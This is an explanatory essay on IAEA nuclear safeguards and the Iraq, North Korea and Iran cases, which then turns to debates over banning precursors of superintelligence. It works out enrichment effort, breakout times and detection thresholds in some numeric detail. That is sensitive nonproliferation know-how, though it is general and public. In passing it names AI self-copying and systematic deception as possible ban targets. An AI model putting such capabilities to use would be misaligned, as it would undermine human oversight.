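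The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is a model agreement that sets the terms of inspection. A state that signs an agreement based on it accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, including material it has failed to declare. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines diversion as removing material from peaceful use for weapons "or for purposes unknown". It is therefore enough for inspectors to show that material is missing and the government cannot account for it, without proving what the government wanted it for. Article 19 of the agreement lets the IAEA's board of governors act even when the agency only cannot verify that nothing has been diverted.

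Safeguards have gaps at both ends of the fuel cycle. Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so inspectors do not check mines under this agreement. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

By the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

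### Keeping the accounts

Operators divide a nuclear site into areas and measure the material that enters and leaves each one. From time to time, usually once a year, they also stop and measure everything in stock. An inspector can then calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kg of uranium-235, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,950 kg and then finds 445 kg in its stores. According to its records, it should have 450 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, because scales have errors and powder sticks inside pipes. The gap matters if it is larger than the known measurement errors can explain.

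Checking for missing material is fairly easy at a power reactor, because fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder are much harder to check, and the difficulty grows with their size. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the standard error of the annual balance is 1 per cent of that amount, a typical assumption for such a plant, it is 80 kg. An inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, can rely on the balance only for losses of at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is enough for more than thirty bombs.

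Plutonium can appear to be missing without any theft. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had separated 206 kg less plutonium over about 25 years than the records of incoming fuel implied. It later attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay, and errors in estimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained.

The IAEA therefore supplements the annual balance by calculating balances more often at large plants, installing its own instruments on the process lines, and taking samples to its laboratories. Inspectors seal containers and put cameras in storage halls so they can be confident that nobody has moved the material between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves behind, which show how highly the uranium was enriched.

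Each of these measures counters a way of cheating. The *Safeguards Glossary* lists several, such as understating what a plant received, overstating what it discarded, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during inspections. Seals make borrowing difficult, and radiation measurements usually expose dummies.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

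The IAEA has to decide how small a loss of material it should be able to detect, and how quickly. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more). For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the amount in an efficient weapon. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

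The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn each form of material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Form of the material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | IAEA's goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same in oxides and other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | one month |
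| The same in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

The conversion times assume that a state has already built its workshops, practised with harmless substitute metals, and finished every other part of the bomb. This is a sensibly cautious assumption, but for the most dangerous materials the goals still allow more time than conversion takes. A government that seized plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished bomb parts before the inspectors came back.

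Some of this is due to cost and inconvenience to operators. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the numbers began as provisional guidelines from a committee of experts for planning inspections. They are not binding, so a state can keep a thousand significant quantities in a sealed and declared store without breaking the rules.

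### Controls on suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. India was outside the NPT, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards.

Before the Indian test, a group of NPT members led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger had drawn up a "trigger list" of materials and specialised equipment that members would export only if the buyer put the nuclear material involved under safeguards. After the test, the main suppliers, including France, which had not joined the NPT, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its common guidelines, published in 1978, also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even under safeguards. In 1992 the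 group added a second list for dual-use goods, such as special steels and precision machine tools.

Unlike the NPT, these guidelines let a supplier refuse to sell an enrichment plant even to a state that has kept all its commitments. They are voluntary, like the Australia Group's controls on chemicals, and critics of both complain that rich exporters are restricting access to technology that the treaties allow.

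Supplier controls have a mixed record. Pakistan had little prospect of openly buying an enrichment plant, so the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, took home centrifuge designs and bought components from European firms one at a time. Pakistan tested bombs in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan and his suppliers also sold designs and machines, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya, partly through a workshop in Malaysia, until the network collapsed in 2003 and 2004. Supplier controls made all of these programmes slower and more expensive, but they did not stop a buyer with money, patience and stolen designs. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also exempted India from its main condition for trade, that buyers place all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards.

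### How much work each level of enrichment takes

The mathematics of enrichment shows why a rule should not set its limit near 90 per cent, the level engineers call weapons-grade, even though that seems the obvious place for it.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). They assign a kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

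V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in. With product P, waste W and feed F in kilograms, that is:

work = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

For example, a plant might enrich natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, to 90 per cent and leave 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, known as tails. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so 1 kg of product requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed and leaves about 217 kg of tails. The values are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the formula gives about 193 SWU.

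A significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg, the amount contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing it takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,360 separative work units (SWU). The formula for separative work also gives the amount of work a plant has already done when the uranium reaches each lower enrichment level.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in hand | Work done so far | Share of the total |
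|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 740 kg | 3,440 SWU | 64% |
| 5% | 530 kg | 3,820 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4,850 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,230 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium for an ordinary power station takes about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. This share varies by a few percentage points depending on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

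Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To enrich the uranium to 5 per cent uranium-235, a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 20 per cent means removing about 105 more, and reaching 60 per cent about 23 more. Going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about 4 more.

A rule that took effect at 90 per cent enrichment would leave no time to respond, and one at 60 per cent would leave very little. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes about 126 separative work units (SWU) per bomb. Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 140 of them could enrich enough for one bomb in a year. Starting from natural uranium, the same output would take about 6,000 centrifuges. A plant with only 140 would be very hard to find.

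### The 2015 deal with Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set limits that the NPT does not contain. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, up from two or three months. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level for fifteen years, and to enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. It also agreed to remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, and to let the IAEA monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops.

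The table gives a rough check of the one-year figure. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contain about 203 kg of uranium, a little over a quarter of the 740 kg a bomb would need at that enrichment level. The stock would save Iran about 945 of the 5,360 SWU. The permitted centrifuges do about 4,550 SWU a year, so the remaining 4,415 would take them a little under twelve months. The negotiators also had to allow in their models for Iran reinstalling the thousands of centrifuges it had put in storage.

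None of the limits would have worked alone. With unlimited centrifuges, Iran could have enriched uranium from 3.67 per cent to 90 per cent in weeks. With an unlimited stock of enriched uranium, even a small plant would have started with two-thirds of the enrichment work already done. If the same 5,060 machines had started from 60 per cent uranium, they would have needed about ten days to produce enough material for one bomb.

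Breakout time covers only the production of fissile material. A state must still build a working weapon, which might take a few months or more than a year, depending on what it has done in secret. The negotiators concentrated on material because weapon-building work is hard to detect.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and stores at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the nuclear material accounts balanced. During the 1980s, Iraq was also working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site.

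After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council sent in inspectors with much wider powers. A defector had described large electromagnetic devices, and in June 1991 a team photographed trucks hauling them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The machines were calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with magnets. The United States had used the method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then largely dropped it as wasteful, and Western intelligence agencies had not expected anybody to revive it. The 1946 consultants had worried that inspectors would miss a factory that worked on an unknown principle, but the one inspectors missed in Iraq used a principle found in 1940s textbooks.

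Iraq also came close to exploiting the inspection timetable. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came about every six months, and the engineers hoped to extract the material before anyone could respond. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

INFCIRC/153 already required the IAEA to cover undeclared material, but in practice its inspectors had checked whether declarations were correct and seldom whether they were complete. In 1992 the agency's board told states to submit plans for a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule normally required plans only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2, which found that some improvements, such as wiping surfaces for particles, needed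 no new powers. Those that did became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, or INFCIRC/540.

The protocol covers earlier stages of the nuclear supply chain than the original agreement. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, and the workshops that make centrifuge parts. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors may visit any of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and may ask to take samples elsewhere.

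Even so, the protocol does not let inspectors search wherever they want, and states can decline to sign it. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For 61 of the others, it could conclude this only about declared material.

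### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, extracting about 90 grams from a few damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors took wipes and samples from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so a laboratory can use the amount that has built up since to work out when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated at least three separation dates, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores.

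The discrepancy could have been grams or enough for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites to find out, something it had never before demanded over a state's objection. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported the matter to the Security Council, which urged the country to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months' notice ran out, but the inspection never took place.

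In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past output. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. For eight years the IAEA used seals and cameras to monitor the rods, which held roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea cut the seals, covered the cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the treaty. It separated the plutonium and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

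Material accounting revealed discrepancies in North Korea's declaration within a year of the first inspection. The later freeze kept the plutonium in its storage cans until 2002, when seals and cameras made it clear that North Korea was ending the freeze. Other governments then had almost four years before the nuclear test, but they had no effective response that they were willing to use. A longer warning might not have changed that.

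Enrichment was harder to follow. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges that it had built at Yongbyon, a site foreign intelligence agencies watched closely by satellite.

### Iran after the deal

Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have made and stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Iran has a history of undeclared work, including plants at Natanz, which an opposition group revealed in 2002, and Fordow, which the American, British and French leaders revealed in 2009. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal until after President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and restored sanctions.

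Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. It passed the 300 kg stockpile limit and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019, then enriched to 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and stopped giving early notice of new plants. From then on the IAEA could no longer check the workshops that made centrifuges. It could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but it gradually lost track of how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere.

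The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025. About 42 kg is enough for one bomb after further enrichment (The Media Line, *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes*; see also the table above), so Iran had enough for about ten. Enriching the whole stock to 90 per cent would take some 1,330 SWU, a quarter of the work needed to make a single bomb from natural uranium. JINSA, an American group that favours strong pressure on Iran, estimated in its *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) that this would take less than a month with the plants Iran had then.

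Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent did not in itself break the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Separate Security Council resolutions order Iran to suspend all enrichment. The 2015 deal ended these resolutions, and European governments brought them back in September 2025. Iran rejects them and says its programme is peaceful.

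Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the IAEA board's vote, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The twelve days of strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the stockpile probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to terms for new inspections, but cancelled the agreement in November.

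In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Since then Iran has allowed inspectors into only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. In its June report, the IAEA acknowledged that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or the number of centrifuges Iran has.

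Iran's fourth enrichment plant worries inspectors most. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe it lies in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran can feed uranium enriched to 60 per cent into even a small working cascade, the damage to its larger plants gives much less protection than if it had to start again from natural uranium.

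Military strikes can destroy centrifuges, and those on Iran probably lengthened its breakout time considerably. But as a result, inspectors no longer know where the nuclear material is. Before the strikes, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. It now has no means of measuring how much remains.

Other governments were slow to use the formal route of reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes how members repeatedly postponed this to give Iran time. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. New sanctions are unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the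 UN Security Council* (2026).

The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November, described no progress. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not seen Iran's for seventeen months. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not continue under the threat of attack, though it promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

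Some Iranian members of parliament want to go further and leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that its supreme interests are in danger. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would lapse, and the IAEA would lose its right to ask where the uranium is.

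## The case for banning precursors of superintelligence

Iran could enrich uranium to 60 per cent without breaking the NPT because the treaty sets no limit on enrichment. Many people who want to ban superintelligence hope to avoid a similar gap by writing early limits into the ban. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, made a legal argument for such limits in a September 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. The post is about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. One commenter objected that AGI is not superintelligence, but still supported her because a company could use AGI to build superintelligence, which would make AGI a precursor.

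Her argument has four premises:

1. A ban that defines its target by outcome, such as "AI that could cause human extinction", cannot apply until it is too late.
2. Nobody can build superintelligence without going through certain steps, and experts can identify them in advance.
3. Lawyers can define those steps, and inspectors can detect them, precisely enough for strict liability, which means that anyone who takes a step is liable whatever they intended.
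4. Banning the steps would leave most beneficial AI intact.

She concludes that governments should ban the steps toward superintelligence. Her candidates, offered only as illustrations, are capabilities such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically.

### Acting before the harm

If a law forbids AI that causes human extinction, no court can apply it in time. A law against AI that *could* cause extinction has more precedent, since governments often punish people for creating a risk. Police can stop a dangerous driver before a crash, for example, but the court that convicts the driver can rely on evidence from a century of crashes. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so a company could always find experts to testify that its next model was not the dangerous one. Hernández is therefore right about how such a ban would work in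 practice, although the main obstacle is proof.

A commenter doubted that many people propose such a ban, since most of the proposals they had seen restrict chips or computing power. Hernández agreed that she had probably put it too broadly, and said she had campaigners in mind. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a draft treaty that forbids superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, the treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a broad ban with narrower rules that apply earlier.

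Hernández cites three areas of law in which, she says, liability depends on neither harm nor intent, but only American export controls fit that description well. An exporter who ships a restricted product without a licence can face a civil penalty even if the mistake was honest and caused no harm. European product liability law makes even a careful manufacturer pay for a defective product, but only after the product has caused damage. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for weak security before any breach, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that they must show intent or negligence.

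She was partly answering the blogger tsvibt, who asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* whether vague definitions are really a problem. Courts judge states of mind all the time. For example, the difference between murder and self-defence depends on what the killer believed. A government could make it a crime to conspire to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description is to make one. If a company hired physicists with the stated goal of blowing up a city, the police would presumably act before it bought uranium. tsvibt thinks such a law would slow the work even if people could evade it, because researchers like to publish and want social approval.

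A law based on intent is a real alternative to technical thresholds, because it also lets the state act early. Hernández replies that society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not one about AGI. She adds that murderers go to prison, while an AI company would probably pay a fine. Such a law would work best now, while companies advertise the goal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called it "a superintelligence research company", as Miotti (2026) notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Once such statements became evidence, companies would stop making them. That would still hinder them, since it is hard to recruit people and raise money for a project nobody may describe. In chemical arms control, governments found they needed both a ban by purpose and schedules of specific chemicals. The ban covered Syria's chlorine attacks when the schedules did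 not, and the schedules give inspectors quantities to check.

### What the nuclear numbers do

Hernández's main evidence that precise limits work comes from nuclear arms control, though each of her examples needs correcting. She says treaties succeeded by banning specific things: 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, tests of any yield, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

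The kilogram figures are the IAEA's significant quantities, which guide inspectors and do not limit what a state may hold. A state that diverted even a single kilogram to a weapon programme would still break its safeguards agreement.

The missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial countries set up in 1987 and which now has 35 members. The MTCR is, by its own description, an informal political understanding that imposes no legal obligations, and it has no means of checking compliance. Its members agree to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. They may build and keep such missiles themselves, and several have much larger ones. The only export the guidelines forbid outright is a factory for making them. This rule supports Hernández's argument better than the number she quotes, because the factory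 is a precursor and the members treat it more strictly than the missile.

Her best example is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The text gives no figure for yield, but its main supporters read it as "zero yield". The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them have not ratified it, according to a conference declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The US Senate refused its consent in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, the Arms Control Association reports.

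Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network, credits the treaty with helping to create a strong norm against testing. That norm is under strain. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting them, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The monitors may be unable to settle such an accusation. The network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and a much smaller test could escape notice. Outsiders therefore cannot fully verify compliance with a limit of zero, even though it is the most exact limit a treaty could set.

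Some arms control treaties set binding numerical limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention caps Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne per country. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, in a treaty that took effect in 1990. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. That treaty ended in 2019 in a dispute over one Russian missile, which the United States said flew farther than 500 km and Russia said had a maximum range of 480 km.

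These corrections leave intact the claims that states can agree on sharp limits and that some limits hold for decades, but not the claim that nuclear treaties work mainly by banning precursors. The central promise of the NPT is not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, which is a ban on the end product. The treaty does not define "nuclear weapon", but it can do without a definition because everyone knows what a bomb is and because inspectors track the material that could become one. States get into trouble mainly for failing to declare or account for that material. The nuclear record therefore supports a ban on superintelligence with compulsory reporting and inspection of the steps toward it, and gives less support to a ban on the steps themselves.

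The corrected examples also fit awkwardly with Hernández's preference for limits on what AI can do. She calls caps on computing power "blunt proxies" that policymakers choose because they are easy to measure. Kilograms of plutonium and numbers of centrifuges are just as blunt, and inspectors use them for the same reason. Of her examples, only the missile guideline concerns what a finished system can do.

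### An unknown route

By 1946 the United States had exploded three atomic bombs, and Acheson's consultants knew what it took to make one. Nobody has built a superintelligence. One commenter on Hernández's post compared today's position to that of the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who could see that nuclear fission was dangerous but could not have written detailed rules for centrifuges.

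The same commenter considered two possibilities. If superintelligence requires training runs 10 or 1,000 times larger than those of 2025, governments could stop it by controlling data centres. But it might instead come from a better algorithm that runs on modest equipment. The commenter's example was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI announced o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024, and about four months later university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. The commenter had no policy to suggest if superintelligence turns out to be that cheap.

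The example is a little less discouraging than it looks, because the university researchers' cheap method depended on a model that a company had already trained at great expense. A cap on large training runs would have limited how good that starting model could be, though it would not have helped with models whose weights were already public. It is unclear how much future shortcuts will depend on expensive models, and the claim that superintelligence has identifiable necessary steps depends heavily on the answer.

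Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a ban is enforceable today because advanced AI needs a large and visible industry, with data centres that use as much power as small cities. He expects better algorithms and chips to shrink that industry, perhaps within a few years, until nobody can monitor it. His argument supports acting soon, but it also implies that the steps a treaty names today might not be necessary for building superintelligence for long.

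Given this uncertainty, another commenter suggested drawing the line too broadly at first and narrowing it as people learn more. The companies that oppose a ban may grow stronger during the wait for an exact definition. The commenter accepted that precise rules are easier to pass. A reader of the newsletter Stress Testing Reality, which carried the same post, also thought red lines should err on the side of caution, since setting them too high could mean extinction. Hernández agrees that campaigners can't wait for a perfect definition. She has praised activists from the group PauseAI for a simple one, which is to stop at the current level of capability.

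The broadest version in the discussion treated every system as AGI unless its builder could show that it was incapable. A model trained only on protein structures would be cleared. Another commenter objected that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon until proven otherwise. A third replied that some things are easy to clear, because there were no nuclear weapons in 1925 and so nothing built to a 1925 design is one. Regulators could clear older kinds of AI in this way if they run at their original scale. The method does not work for new general-purpose models, because a model that fails a test for an ability may still have it.

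A ban could also cover one specific step, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China agree to this ban and that the United States give China equal access to computer chips in return. The ban would target the process many people fear most without having to specify exactly how superintelligence would be built. Its drafters would have to define where ordinary help with programming ends and self-improvement begins.

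### Careful drafting or political will

One commenter thought a ban's wording mattered much less than fear, and that a ban would work only when American and Chinese leaders viscerally believed superintelligence would kill them and their children. Those leaders would then publish a long list of forbidden activities, declare any unlisted route to superintelligence forbidden too, and threaten joint military action against violators. The commenter pointed out that governments enforce limits on fissile material with sanctions and air strikes, and that legal skill seldom decides disputes about those limits.

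Hernández thought a ban would fail because, whatever the leaders felt, companies would tell their in-house lawyers to find a way around the signed text. She compared this to tax law, where multinationals stay just inside the rules and, she guessed, get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what the rules were meant to stop. She had also heard from people who worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies' feedback weakened successive drafts, even though signing the code was voluntary. She saw the same weakness in the EU's existing ban on certain AI practices, which covers selling and using the systems but not developing them, and is usually enforced with a fine that a large firm can treat as a business expense.

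The nuclear record offers some evidence that both political will and treaty wording matter. Better wording would not have helped with North Korea, because other governments had no response they were willing to use. In Iran, the lack of a limit on enrichment did matter, because the IAEA's board could not treat the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as a breach in itself. Political will probably decides whether a treaty restrains a state, but wording counts for more with a company that expects to defend itself in court.

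There is also reason to doubt that leaders will become frightened in time. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that information technologies have many uses and their harms are hard to see, so leaders feel less urgency about controlling them, especially if doing so means giving up a national advantage.

A lawyer working in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample to the claim that bright lines are necessary. The authority, he wrote, keeps its lines vague on purpose and decides for itself when a clever scheme has broken the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernández replied that companies might move their most dangerous projects to another country. The lawyer answered that any global treaty has to deal with that problem.

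His example weakens her case for domestic law. Several European countries that write detailed tax rules also have a general rule against abusing them, so legislators can have both. This approach is harder to copy in a treaty. Japan's system works because one professional body has the power to decide and companies accept its decisions, whereas the IAEA's board is made up of governments, and it put off reporting Iran for more than a year.

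### Proxies that drift from their purpose

The United States banned many semi-automatic rifles as assault weapons from 1994 to 2004. The law named particular models and also covered rifles that combined features such as a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and sold guns that fired the same way. The commenter who prioritized political will cited this ban as an example of detailed rules with little connection to their goal. Hernández replied that the definitions, whatever their flaws, made the ban usable in law.

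Lawyers call a feature like the bayonet mount a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for the rule's actual concern. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses a term from AI research, misspecification, for cases where the proxy fails to match the rule's purpose. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is far easier to enforce than an order to drive safely. The mismatch becomes a problem when it grows or when someone learns to exploit it.

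The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full orbit. This could have let the missile approach from a direction that early-warning radar did not cover, but American officials accepted that it did not break the treaty. The two countries agreed to close this gap in a 1979 treaty, which the US Senate never approved.

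American export controls on supercomputers show how a proxy can go out of date. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so it raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link many cheap, unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer measured what the government cared about. The government kept using this kind of limit until 2006.

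A limit on the computing power used to train AI faces the same pressure, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result. The limit then restricts harmless projects above it while dangerous ones fall below it. Capability tests have a different weakness. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how developers organise their work around public benchmarks and safety audits, which makes the scores less informative. Replacing each outdated test with a better one leaves regulators permanently behind, so Gasser et al. want oversight that can detect when its own measures are failing.

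*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. American officials have managed quick updates. After Nvidia redesigned its best AI chips to fall just outside the export limits of October 2022 and sold the new versions in China, the Commerce Department restricted those too, a year after the original limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a built-in purpose rule, but its members took 28 years to list the Novichok agents. An AI treaty could hardly work at that speed, so it would need a body with the power to change its numerical limits. Governments are usually reluctant to give an international body so much discretion.

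*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the belief that fast technological change calls for fast lawmaking, and warns against detailed rules written out of fear. This caution is sensible for most technologies, because legislators can correct mistakes once they see the harm. Hernández's case rests on the possibility of a mistake that nobody would survive to correct. A reader who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, or probably manageable, has little reason to accept rules with so many known defects.

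### Whether a general-purpose technology can fit

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the whole comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Much of it is also partly open source, so anyone can download and modify it.

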